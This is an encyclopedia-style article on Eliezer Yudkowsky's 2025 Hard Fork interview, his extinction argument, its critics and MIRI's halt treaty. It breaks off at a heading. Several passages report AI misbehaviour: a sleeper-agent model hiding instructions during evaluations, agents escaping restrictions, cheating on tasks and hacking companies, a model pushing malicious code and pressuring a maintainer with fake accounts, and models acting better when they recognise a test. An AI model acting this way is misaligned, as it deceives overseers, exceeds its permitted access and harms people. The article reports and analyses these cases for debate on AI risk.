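# Eliezer Yudkowsky's September 2025 interview on the Hard Fork podcast

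## The episode, the guest and the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for about twenty years that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. He made that case on 12 September 2025 on Hard Fork, the New York Times' weekly technology podcast, hosted by technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. His book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale four days later. The interview raised three questions that people still argue over: whether extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a machine far smarter than humans, whether governments could stop the work, and whether a message as blunt as the book's title helps or hurts its cause.

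The interview is the second part of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), a 72-minute episode. The first part covers Apple's autumn product launch, and Yudkowsky comes on after about 26 minutes. A second version leaves out the iPhone discussion. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a roundup of early responses to the book, links to both versions. In the show notes, the hosts call Yudkowsky "one of the most fascinating people in A.I." and say he will explain why AI development should stop now and how he thinks that could happen.

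### Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI

On the same day, the Times published Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). DT Next ran the profile in India as *DoomsdAI*, and most of what follows about Yudkowsky's life comes from it.

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school after eighth grade because of chronic health problems. He taught himself computer science and joined an online circle of futurists called the Extropians. At first he wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do everything a human brain can, which he now wants to stop. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him as a teenager, told Roose that Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else was smart enough to build it. In 2005 Yudkowsky moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on "friendly AI", meaning AI that would share human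 values and care about human welfare. The longer he worked on it, the less possible it looked. The difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend is now usually called the alignment problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its history is awkward for people who want the field to stop. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Google bought the company four years later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yudkowsky and Soares admit this in the book, in a passage about effects they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". *Book Review*, an online review that quotes the passage, goes further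 and says the effort "backfired spectacularly".

By 2022 Yudkowsky had more or less given up. In a post that some readers took for an April Fools' joke, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard", and that he and MIRI would turn to helping people face the end, a strategy he named "death with dignity". A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare describes his pessimism as stable since then, but his strategy changed. Three years after the post he was on a publicity tour, asking the public to demand a treaty, and Roose reports that friends found him happier and less inclined to give up.

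Nate Soares, the book's other author, is MIRI's president and did not appear on the episode. He worked at Microsoft and Google before he turned to alignment, according to the notes for *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a podcast interview with both men. He seems to have contributed to the book mainly by cutting text. He joked to Roose that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" while he himself wrote "another negative 200%". Yudkowsky writes at great length. His Harry Potter fan fiction, which several employees of leading AI companies have told Roose inspired their choice of career, exceeds 600,000 words. In a blog review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits Soares with softening Yudkowsky's brusque style.

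### What the hosts had said before

Roose had been a columnist at the Times since 2017. Newton, formerly Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, founded the newsletter Platformer in October 2020, according to his author page there, *Casey Newton*. They launched Hard Fork in October 2022. Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that ChatGPT came out only weeks later, so AI had been a staple of the show nearly from the start.

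Roose and Newton had both already heard Yudkowsky make his case in person. In late 2024 they went to the Curve, a conference in Berkeley whose organisers wanted to bring together people who fear AI and people who want it to move faster. On Hard Fork that December, Roose asked Newton for the most memorable thing he had attended. Newton chose a session hosted by Yudkowsky called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a phrase that would not appear on a book cover for most of another year. The session lasted about an hour, and people fired questions at Yudkowsky throughout. Newton remembered him saying that running away to a cabin would not help, because the machine would find you there. Perhaps a drone would kill you, or perhaps you would start coughing and die within a few days.

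Newton called Yudkowsky polarising and placed him at one extreme of the debate, but gave a reason to listen to him. He said that more than a decade earlier, Yudkowsky's community had looked at progress in neural networks and correctly predicted very powerful models before long. He allowed that the field might yet hit a limit nobody foresaw. His argument deserves some weight, but less than it first seems to. The community was right about how capable the systems would become. The claim that a sufficiently capable system will kill everyone is about what goals such a system would have and whether people could stop it, and a good record on capability is only indirect evidence on those questions.

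Roose was cooler, though he respected people who had held a consistent position for so long and did not doubt their sincerity. He thought they had "a messaging problem". Some of them had expected danger from GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and had worried again over GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the public saw scams and deepfakes. He thought they needed better evidence and said, half-joking, that they also needed a really good science-fiction film. The conference had not changed his opinion of where AI was heading. Newton, by contrast, said he came away taking AI more seriously and meaning to make it a larger part of his reporting, since until then he had not fully committed to the idea that superintelligence could arrive within about five years.

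In February 2026, Newton told listeners that his fiancé works for Anthropic, according to the encyclopedia entry *Casey Newton*. Anthropic is one of the companies Yudkowsky wants shut down by law. Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*, reported that Roose would leave the New York Times in August 2026 to start a media venture about AI with Newton.

### The profile in the Times

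Roose's profile is the best guide to what at least one of the hosts thought on the day, because he makes the objections in it under his own name. He had met with Yudkowsky several times over the preceding months. Yudkowsky resisted at first, arguing that rational people should care about ideas and not personalities, but agreed partly because he hoped to win people over.

The piece opens with Yudkowsky telling Roose, at their first meeting, that there was a 99.5 per cent chance AI would kill him. Roose later raised researchers' progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theory, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. Roose also asked whether he should care as much about the harm AI was already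 doing, such as lost jobs and users sliding into delusion. Yudkowsky granted that some of the harm was real, but compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and said nobody would have told Szilard to spend all his time on the factory workers poisoned by radium paint. When Roose brought up benefits such as cures and tutors, Yudkowsky accepted them too, but said they were not worth exterminating all life on Earth.

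The first of these replies is the weakest because its comparison with the physicist assumes the certainty it is supposed to defend. The physicist is confident about falling rocks because people have watched many rocks fall, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

Roose was not persuaded by the more extreme parts of the argument. He did not think alignment was a lost cause, and he saw "essentially no chance" of stopping AI development through treaties and controls on chips. But he gave the authors some credit for "putting their cards on the table" at a time when most talk about AI risk was bland. Mowshowitz, whose views are much closer to Yudkowsky's, judged the profile fair and mostly accurate, which was high praise by his standards for the Times, though he found little in it that would be new to his own readers.

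The show notes list the profile as further reading, along with *AI as Normal Technology, revisited*, a column from Newton's newsletter, Platformer. The column discusses the best-known rival view, called AI as normal technology, which holds that AI will spread slowly and that people will be able to keep it under control. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises the case that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made for it in April 2025: AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. Platformer objected that the transformation Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades may already have arrived.

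### The book and its central claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 256-page book for general readers. Its first part explains that companies make modern AI by training a neural network instead of writing the system line by line, and that training adjusts billions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody can read. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that a powerful enough system would end up with aims its makers never chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. The second part tells the story of Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company, which escapes its makers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. They offer the story as one illustration of what might happen and don't claim to predict the details. The third part compares alignment with other kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to undo, such as space probes and nuclear reactors, and calls for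 an enforced international treaty to halt work that makes AI more capable. The book uses parables and historical cases throughout, and a large online supplement answers objections.

The authors use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. They write that if any group anywhere builds such a system "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. This claim is conditional, though it is easy to confuse with a forecast. It gives no date for superintelligence and leaves open the possibility that people will decide not to build it, which is the outcome the authors are campaigning for.

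P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is usually unconditional. Roose put his own at between 5 and 10 per cent, called it a "vibes-based measure", and concluded that it made him "a tame moderate" next to Yudkowsky. The gap between 5 and 99.5 per cent mixes several disagreements. A person could accept the conditional claim and still have a low P(doom) because they think superintelligence is a long way off or that governments will step in. The journalist Matthew Yglesias came close to this position in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. Yglesias did not count himself a doomer because he did not believe superintelligence was imminent, but he agreed that releasing one at the present level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous. Yudkowsky has lost patience with the figures. A profile that begins with one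 of his own quotes him telling Roose, "Stop making up these numbers."

### The tour and the running order

The Hard Fork interview came early in a long book tour. Sam Harris released a conversation with both authors on publication day, 16 September. Yudkowsky later appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast at the Times and, on 25 October, on the Modern Wisdom episode *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). The news site Semafor and the podcaster Liron Shapira also ran interviews around the launch.

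The outline below follows an unofficial timed summary of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025), which does not show which host raised which point. Its times are approximate, since it has the last segment starting at 1:12:03 in an episode listed as 72 minutes long, but the proportions are still clear. The argument that AI would cause human extinction and the call for a moratorium take up about 34 minutes without a break. The discussion of politics, allies, violence and critics fills the last 15 minutes or less. Much of that last part is about the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as open to discussion at a given time.

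| Start | Subject |
|---|---|
| 26:13 | The book's thesis: why superintelligence would lead to extinction, and the case for strict international controls |
| 1:00:23 | The political climate: the Trump administration's push for faster AI, and Nvidia's lobbying against limits on chip sales to China |
| 1:01:52 | What might change minds: the example of nuclear war, the effect of ChatGPT's release, a possible future catastrophe |
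| 1:04:45 | Whether to form a coalition with people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as the loss of jobs |
| 1:06:28 | Hunger strikes and violent threats against AI companies, and why individual violence would not help |
| 1:09:36 | Critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees an "apocalypse cult", and whether they have a technical plan for control |
| 1:12:03 | Advice to listeners: press elected representatives for a treaty, and be wary of AI companions |

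## The case for near-certain extinction and the challenges to it

Yudkowsky spent the longest part of the interview explaining why he thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone. The unofficial summary of Hard Fork reduces this part to a few lines, but news reports quote some of it, and MIRI's online essay *The Problem* gives the same reasoning in full. The argument makes four claims, about how companies build AI, what an AI would want, what it would do to people, and why nobody could correct the mistake. A critic needs to weaken only one of them, because extinction is nearly certain only if all four hold.

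### How the argument works

The argument starts from the fact that companies train neural networks rather than design their behaviour. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compared writing the learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Hinton added that researchers don't really understand how the resulting networks work.

Yudkowsky then argues that training won't determine what such a system wants. "Wanting" here means persistently pursuing a goal, which doesn't require feelings. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes tactics when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. An AI would need the same persistence to finish long projects in an unpredictable world, and companies are trying to build such AI because it is useful. But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while a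 system is weak. Natural selection, for example, favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served that purpose well until people invented junk food. MIRI worries that developers have no method for giving a system a particular goal and checking that the system has it. It is less worried that they will choose a bad goal.

When the podcast conversation touched on whether chatbots sound too progressive, Yudkowsky said that teaching a system to talk a certain way is very different from getting it to act that way once it is smarter than you, according to ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*.

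Yudkowsky next argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would drive humans extinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, material and control, and people use energy and material and might interfere with the system's control. Business Insider's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky telling the hosts that a very powerful system with no interest in your survival "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect". He said it might kill people on purpose to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of the heat it produces. The Earth can radiate only so much heat, and if an AI kept adding fusion plants and computing centres, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

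MIRI disputes the economic argument that a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one, pointing out that people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars. To judge who would win a conflict, it asks readers to imagine the AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, which amounts to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects such minds to find ways of needing fewer of them.

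The last claim is that humanity gets one try. Engineers normally make a dangerous technology safe by building it, watching what fails and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their ideas only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point. According to ForkLog, Yudkowsky told the hosts that even a clever scheme for making a superintelligence love or protect people would miss such a narrow target on the first try, and that nobody would be left to try again.

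The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review by someone who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, finds the claim about power the most convincing. The reviewer compares plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. But the reviewer thinks the book hardly defends its assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. MIRI answers that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. That is plausible for an agent running a company but less obviously true of a system that proves a theorem and stops. The difference may not matter much in practice, though, because companies are building agents.

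### What the chatbots prove

Yudkowsky said that chatbots had encouraged users to kill themselves, and he took this as a sign that developers' control over AI lags behind its abilities. According to ForkLog, he added that every copy of a model is the same AI, so a model that talks one person into psychosis is the one everyone else is using, whereas a cruel therapist harms only his own patients. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven companies whose chatbots minors use.

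The inference rests on the chatbot makers' failure to prevent these conversations, despite strong commercial reasons to do so. It does not require the chatbots to want anyone dead.

Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, attributes the behaviour to an ordinary commercial motive, since flattering chatbots keep people talking, which makes money. If she is right, the cases partly reflect what companies chose to reward. But a company that can't remove the harmful side effects of its own incentives doesn't have good control of its product. The chatbots are decent evidence that control lags behind capability, but much weaker evidence that a smarter system would pursue a goal of its own against people trying to stop it.

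### Slow spread and good behaviour

One objection, drawn from the view of AI as normal technology, is that if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, people will have decades to find faults and write rules, and no single system will get far enough ahead to take over. This objection could hold even if alignment is hard, because slow spread would keep a badly aligned system from getting the chance to do much.

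Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar point by going through the obstacles that the fictional AI Sable overcomes. A company with better security might stop Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and a better-protected laboratory might stop it from starting a pandemic. Cheap language models could read everything a powerful one writes and look for signs of a plot. Billions of other AI agents might also resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that they might cooperate with each other instead.

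One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that AI can contribute to its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees AI development becoming more and more automated. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would give little protection against a system that became dangerous inside the laboratory that made it.

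A simpler objection is that today's models mostly behave well. Collier points out that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025 and that it was extremely rare for it to be openly hostile. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add that companies keep giving models new tools and using them in situations that weren't in their training, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them plotting to kill everyone. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that they say critics accuse of doing work that will destroy the world.

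MIRI replies that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. If you watched someone play a board game and they knew you were there, you would not learn whether they would abuse high office. MIRI cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment of January 2024, in which a model trained to have secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations. Barnett and colleagues think this kind of reasoning would justify suspecting anybody. A colleague who brings cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

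The cookie example is of limited help because people trust the colleague based on long experience of humans, very few of whom turned out to be poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. But MIRI's reply also weakens Yudkowsky's use of chatbots' bad behaviour as evidence. If friendly behaviour is almost no evidence of a model's goals, unfriendly behaviour in the same models can't be strong evidence either.

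The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is the right comparison for training. Barnett and colleagues observe that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection, but says that both settle on simple solutions that are just good enough. The comparison with upbringing gives some reason to expect training to instil values, but a child starts with a human brain, and nobody knows how much of the result depends on that.

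### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

Collier also worries about superintelligence, but she disagrees with the book mainly about how quickly AI will advance. Yudkowsky has long expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it. He once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, researchers can learn from each generation of models and will have more than one chance. She complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and then relies on it throughout.

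Barnett and colleagues make the same case using Microsoft, a company that nobody could simply switch off but that could not conquer the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, and people will be able to find and correct problems.

Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of Collier's essay by saying his argument does not depend on fast takeoff. The book's online supplement explains why with a story about enslaved dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once they are adults they will join together and roast you. Kraus quotes a plainer version from the same supplement, which says that an AI you can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Expecting old methods to work on the new system would be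 like testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

Yudkowsky is right that even if progress is slow, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody could undo its success. This shows that people must not fail at that point, but not that they will. For near-certainty, he also has to show that lessons from systems just below that threshold would be almost useless above it. Lessons can carry over to new conditions, as they did when engineers tested spacecraft on Earth and then landed them on Mars. Kraus says Yudkowsky and his co-author never make clear why they expect such a clean break. The most obvious reason to expect one is a large jump in ability. Without such a fast takeoff, the argument still supports serious danger, but the case for near-certain extinction is much weaker.

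Gradual progress also helps only if people use the time. Christiano's timetable would leave little of it.

### Whether anything could count against the thesis

Barnett and colleagues also make a broader criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's method. They say the two men did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, yet treat each new development as compatible with what they always believed. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences, and none about the systems that come before, is unfalsifiable in practice because no observation could prove it wrong in time to be useful.

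As evidence of "alien drives", the book's supplement lists models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They have a point about the word "alien". But a reader who commented on their essay noted that the danger does not depend on the drives being alien, since one human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, because that person would want things other people don't.

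The charge that the argument can't be tested is fair for its final claim, since nobody would be left to record that extinction had happened, but less fair for the steps leading there. MIRI predicts that as AI systems get better at long tasks, they will look more goal-directed and will treat human interference as an obstacle. Anyone can compare that prediction with how AI agents behave now.

### Evidence from 2026

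Incidents with AI agents at OpenAI in 2026 gave it some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that in May, agents began escaping their restrictions inside the company and soon reached the internet. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and by July agents were hacking other companies. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, but the public learned only in August that it had been much worse than the company first implied. The delay weakens Kraus's objection that the world in the Sable story is implausibly slow to notice what is going on, although people did find the agents and stop them.

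A similar incident happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. During a cybersecurity test with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

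This is close to the distinction Yudkowsky drew on the podcast between how a system talks and how it acts. The model could give the right answer about harm but didn't act on it in the middle of a task. It's also better evidence than the chatbots, because the model was working towards an objective and a person was in its way. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is what Barnett and colleagues would expect from a company that finds faults and fixes them. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be that they behaved better because they recognised the test.

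Also in October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

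METR's reasoning supports Yudkowsky more than its conclusion does. If a model is safe because it is weak, a stronger one may not be. But these incidents took place below the threshold, where people can still recover from mistakes, so they can't show whether the eventual chance of extinction is 98 per cent or 10.

### What the percentages measure

Soares put the book's conditional claim a little more cautiously to the political scientist Yascha Mounk, calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superintelligence. P(doom) also depends on how likely it is that someone will build one. The invented figures below show how to combine these two probabilities, assuming that AI can't cause extinction if nobody builds a superintelligence.

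| Chance of extinction if someone builds it | Chance that someone builds it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | about 69% |
| 98% | 10% | about 10% |
| 14% | 70% | about 10% |

The last two rows give the same P(doom) for opposite reasons. The first of them describes a person who accepts the book's thesis but doubts that anyone will build the machine, while the last row describes someone who expects the machine but thinks humanity would probably survive it. Roose's 5 to 10 per cent could come from either, although his view that alignment was not a lost cause puts him nearer the last row. An overall figure of 99.5 per cent, like the one Yudkowsky gave Roose, requires the chance that the machine is built and the chance that it then kills everyone to each be at least that high. It therefore includes a forecast that governments will fail to stop the work, as well as a judgement about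 the technology.

Other well-known estimates also differ in the outcomes and conditions they cover. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Mowshowitz summarises Christiano's estimate as a 50 per cent chance of disaster, though not necessarily extinction, if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Pinker (2026) reports in the sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Hinton has said 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate these figures, so they are best read as rough statements of how worried each person is.

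A person who puts the chance of extinction far below 98 per cent can still want the work to stop. The Argument compares Yudkowsky's attitude to that of someone who thinks an aeroplane has an even chance of crashing, and who would ground it before letting the engineers run their tests. Few people would board even if the chance were one in ten. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 830 million deaths.

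The lower figure matters more for how long a halt should last. Nobody loses anything by waiting for superintelligence if it is almost certain to kill everyone. But if the chance is 10 per cent, people will die during the delay of diseases that it might have cured, and each further year has to reduce the risk by enough to justify those deaths. Christiano wants to pause progress on frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready, while MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. A 10 per cent risk is ample reason for Christiano's pause, but it justifies a halt lasting generations only for someone who also gives great weight to the people who would live afterwards.

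## Whether an international halt could work

Yudkowsky ended the interview by telling listeners to press their elected representatives for a worldwide treaty on AI. The unofficial summary of Hard Fork gives little detail about the treaty he wanted, but the book describes one and MIRI has published two drafts. The shorter draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is part of the book's online supplement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the longer one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

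### How the halt would operate

Software is easy to copy and hide, so both drafts focus on the chips that train it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the longer draft points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could count new chips at these few companies. They would need sales records, electricity data, informants and intelligence agencies to find the chips already sold.

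The book suggests making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs) of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's drafts set the limit at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more would have to register them and keep them in a monitored facility. Companies would still own their chips and could leave large data centres where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely.

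The longer draft also limits the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are far below current practice. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a larger successor.

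The chip limit is meant to make the training limit hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Better algorithms would weaken that protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years the same 16 chips could do in under three months what takes two years today.

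For that reason the drafts also restrict research into stronger training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

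Inspectors would watch the registered data centres with tamper-proof cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declaration. If inspectors could not tell what a centre's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Any member country could request an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans on a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility.

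The plan is weakest in its dependence on the United States and China, its two most important members. The longer draft puts them in charge of an executive council that decides by consensus, so the council could not rule against either of them. A member could also leave with a year's notice. The others could use that year to try to prevent it from building superintelligence, but it is hard to see how they would do this if it had nuclear weapons and refused to cooperate. The treaty would hold only as long as both governments believed they were safer in it. Scher and colleagues say it might have to hold for decades, since they would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had built up a record of success over years.

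### The political objection

About an hour into the episode, the conversation turned to whether an international halt was politically possible. The Trump administration was pushing for faster AI development, and Nvidia was lobbying against restrictions on chip sales to China. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

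Nvidia could still sell AI chips to China if the United States and China both joined the treaty, because MIRI's annotated draft presumes that members may sell chips to each other as long as inspectors track them. Until they join, however, each untracked sale adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find. Under the treaty, Nvidia would also lose the customers who buy chips to train ever-larger models.

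According to the summary, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why governments might change course. The first is that leaders avoided nuclear war to save themselves, their families and their countries, and they could avoid superintelligence for the same reason. The second is that opinion can shift quickly after a single event, as it did when ChatGPT came out, and a future AI catastrophe might shift it again.

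Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) supports the second reason, arguing that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis. That is a good reason to draft a treaty before anyone is ready to sign it. But a shock does not necessarily move governments toward a halt. ChatGPT made more people worry about AI, but it also started the commercial race that Yudkowsky wants to stop.

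MIRI's researchers have also described a slower route, in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other about large training runs, then test ways to verify limits, and only then agree to stop. The book's supplement does not recommend starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

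### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Leaders have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Each side knew what the bombs did to cities and expected the other to strike back, so leaders could see that starting a war might be suicidal without accepting a contested theory. But a leader who thinks that superintelligence will probably obey whoever builds it first could see self-preservation as a reason to race. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works only on leaders who already take the danger seriously, although they do not need to share his near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough.

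Detection is a closer match, at least for large projects. MIRI expects intelligence services to easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and thinks that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could become quite difficult. The legal limit of 16 is far below that, so governments would have to rely on police work and sales records. A more modest rule has a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

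After finding the chips, inspectors would also have to determine how they were being used, without stealing commercial or military secrets. An inspector can learn something important from highly enriched uranium itself, but the same AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions or train a new model. MIRI thinks chips could eventually do some of this checking themselves, but cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that a capable government could not easily defeat.

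Few companies can train the most advanced models, and the chip supply depends on even fewer. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services could therefore work without including every country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also bases international controls on the chip supply. He proposes counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but his plan is for governing and developing frontier AI, not halting it.

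The NPT has probably limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of the treaty he models on the NPT. His treaty would therefore have to work better than the NPT has.

The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation is weakest on commercial value. Companies don't make money by exploding nuclear bombs, and the NPT lets countries without them use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. MIRI proposes a similar bargain, in which members may buy chips and run existing AI under supervision. But AI companies compete by releasing more capable models, and Yudkowsky thinks the general ability that customers pay for will become lethal. A halt would prevent companies from developing the next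 models they plan to sell. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the cost to companies and financial markets, and the loss of the benefits that better AI would bring.

### Why he rejected individual violence

At about 66 minutes, the conversation moved to hunger strikes and violent threats against AI companies. According to the summary, Yudkowsky strongly advised against violence by individuals. He argued that it would not stop a worldwide problem and would make it harder to get the treaties and cooperation that could stop it.

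The first part follows from the number of competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Attacking one American laboratory would gain far less time, because its American rivals would carry on. The second part is also convincing. Inspectors would depend on researchers to give interviews and report violations, and researchers who feared attack would be less likely to help. Attacks would also make it easier for governments to treat everyone who wanted a treaty as a security threat.

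This appears inconsistent with the treaty, which allows military strikes. But the draft puts conditions on strikes that a lone attacker cannot meet. A government would have to explain publicly why it was acting, limit harm to bystanders, try other methods first except in an emergency, and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. The council would also review its actions. Above all, a country would know in advance which activities could bring a strike and could avoid one by not doing them. The strikes could still start a war. MIRI answers that frightened governments might attack such projects even without a treaty, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would make this less likely.

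### Bills in Congress

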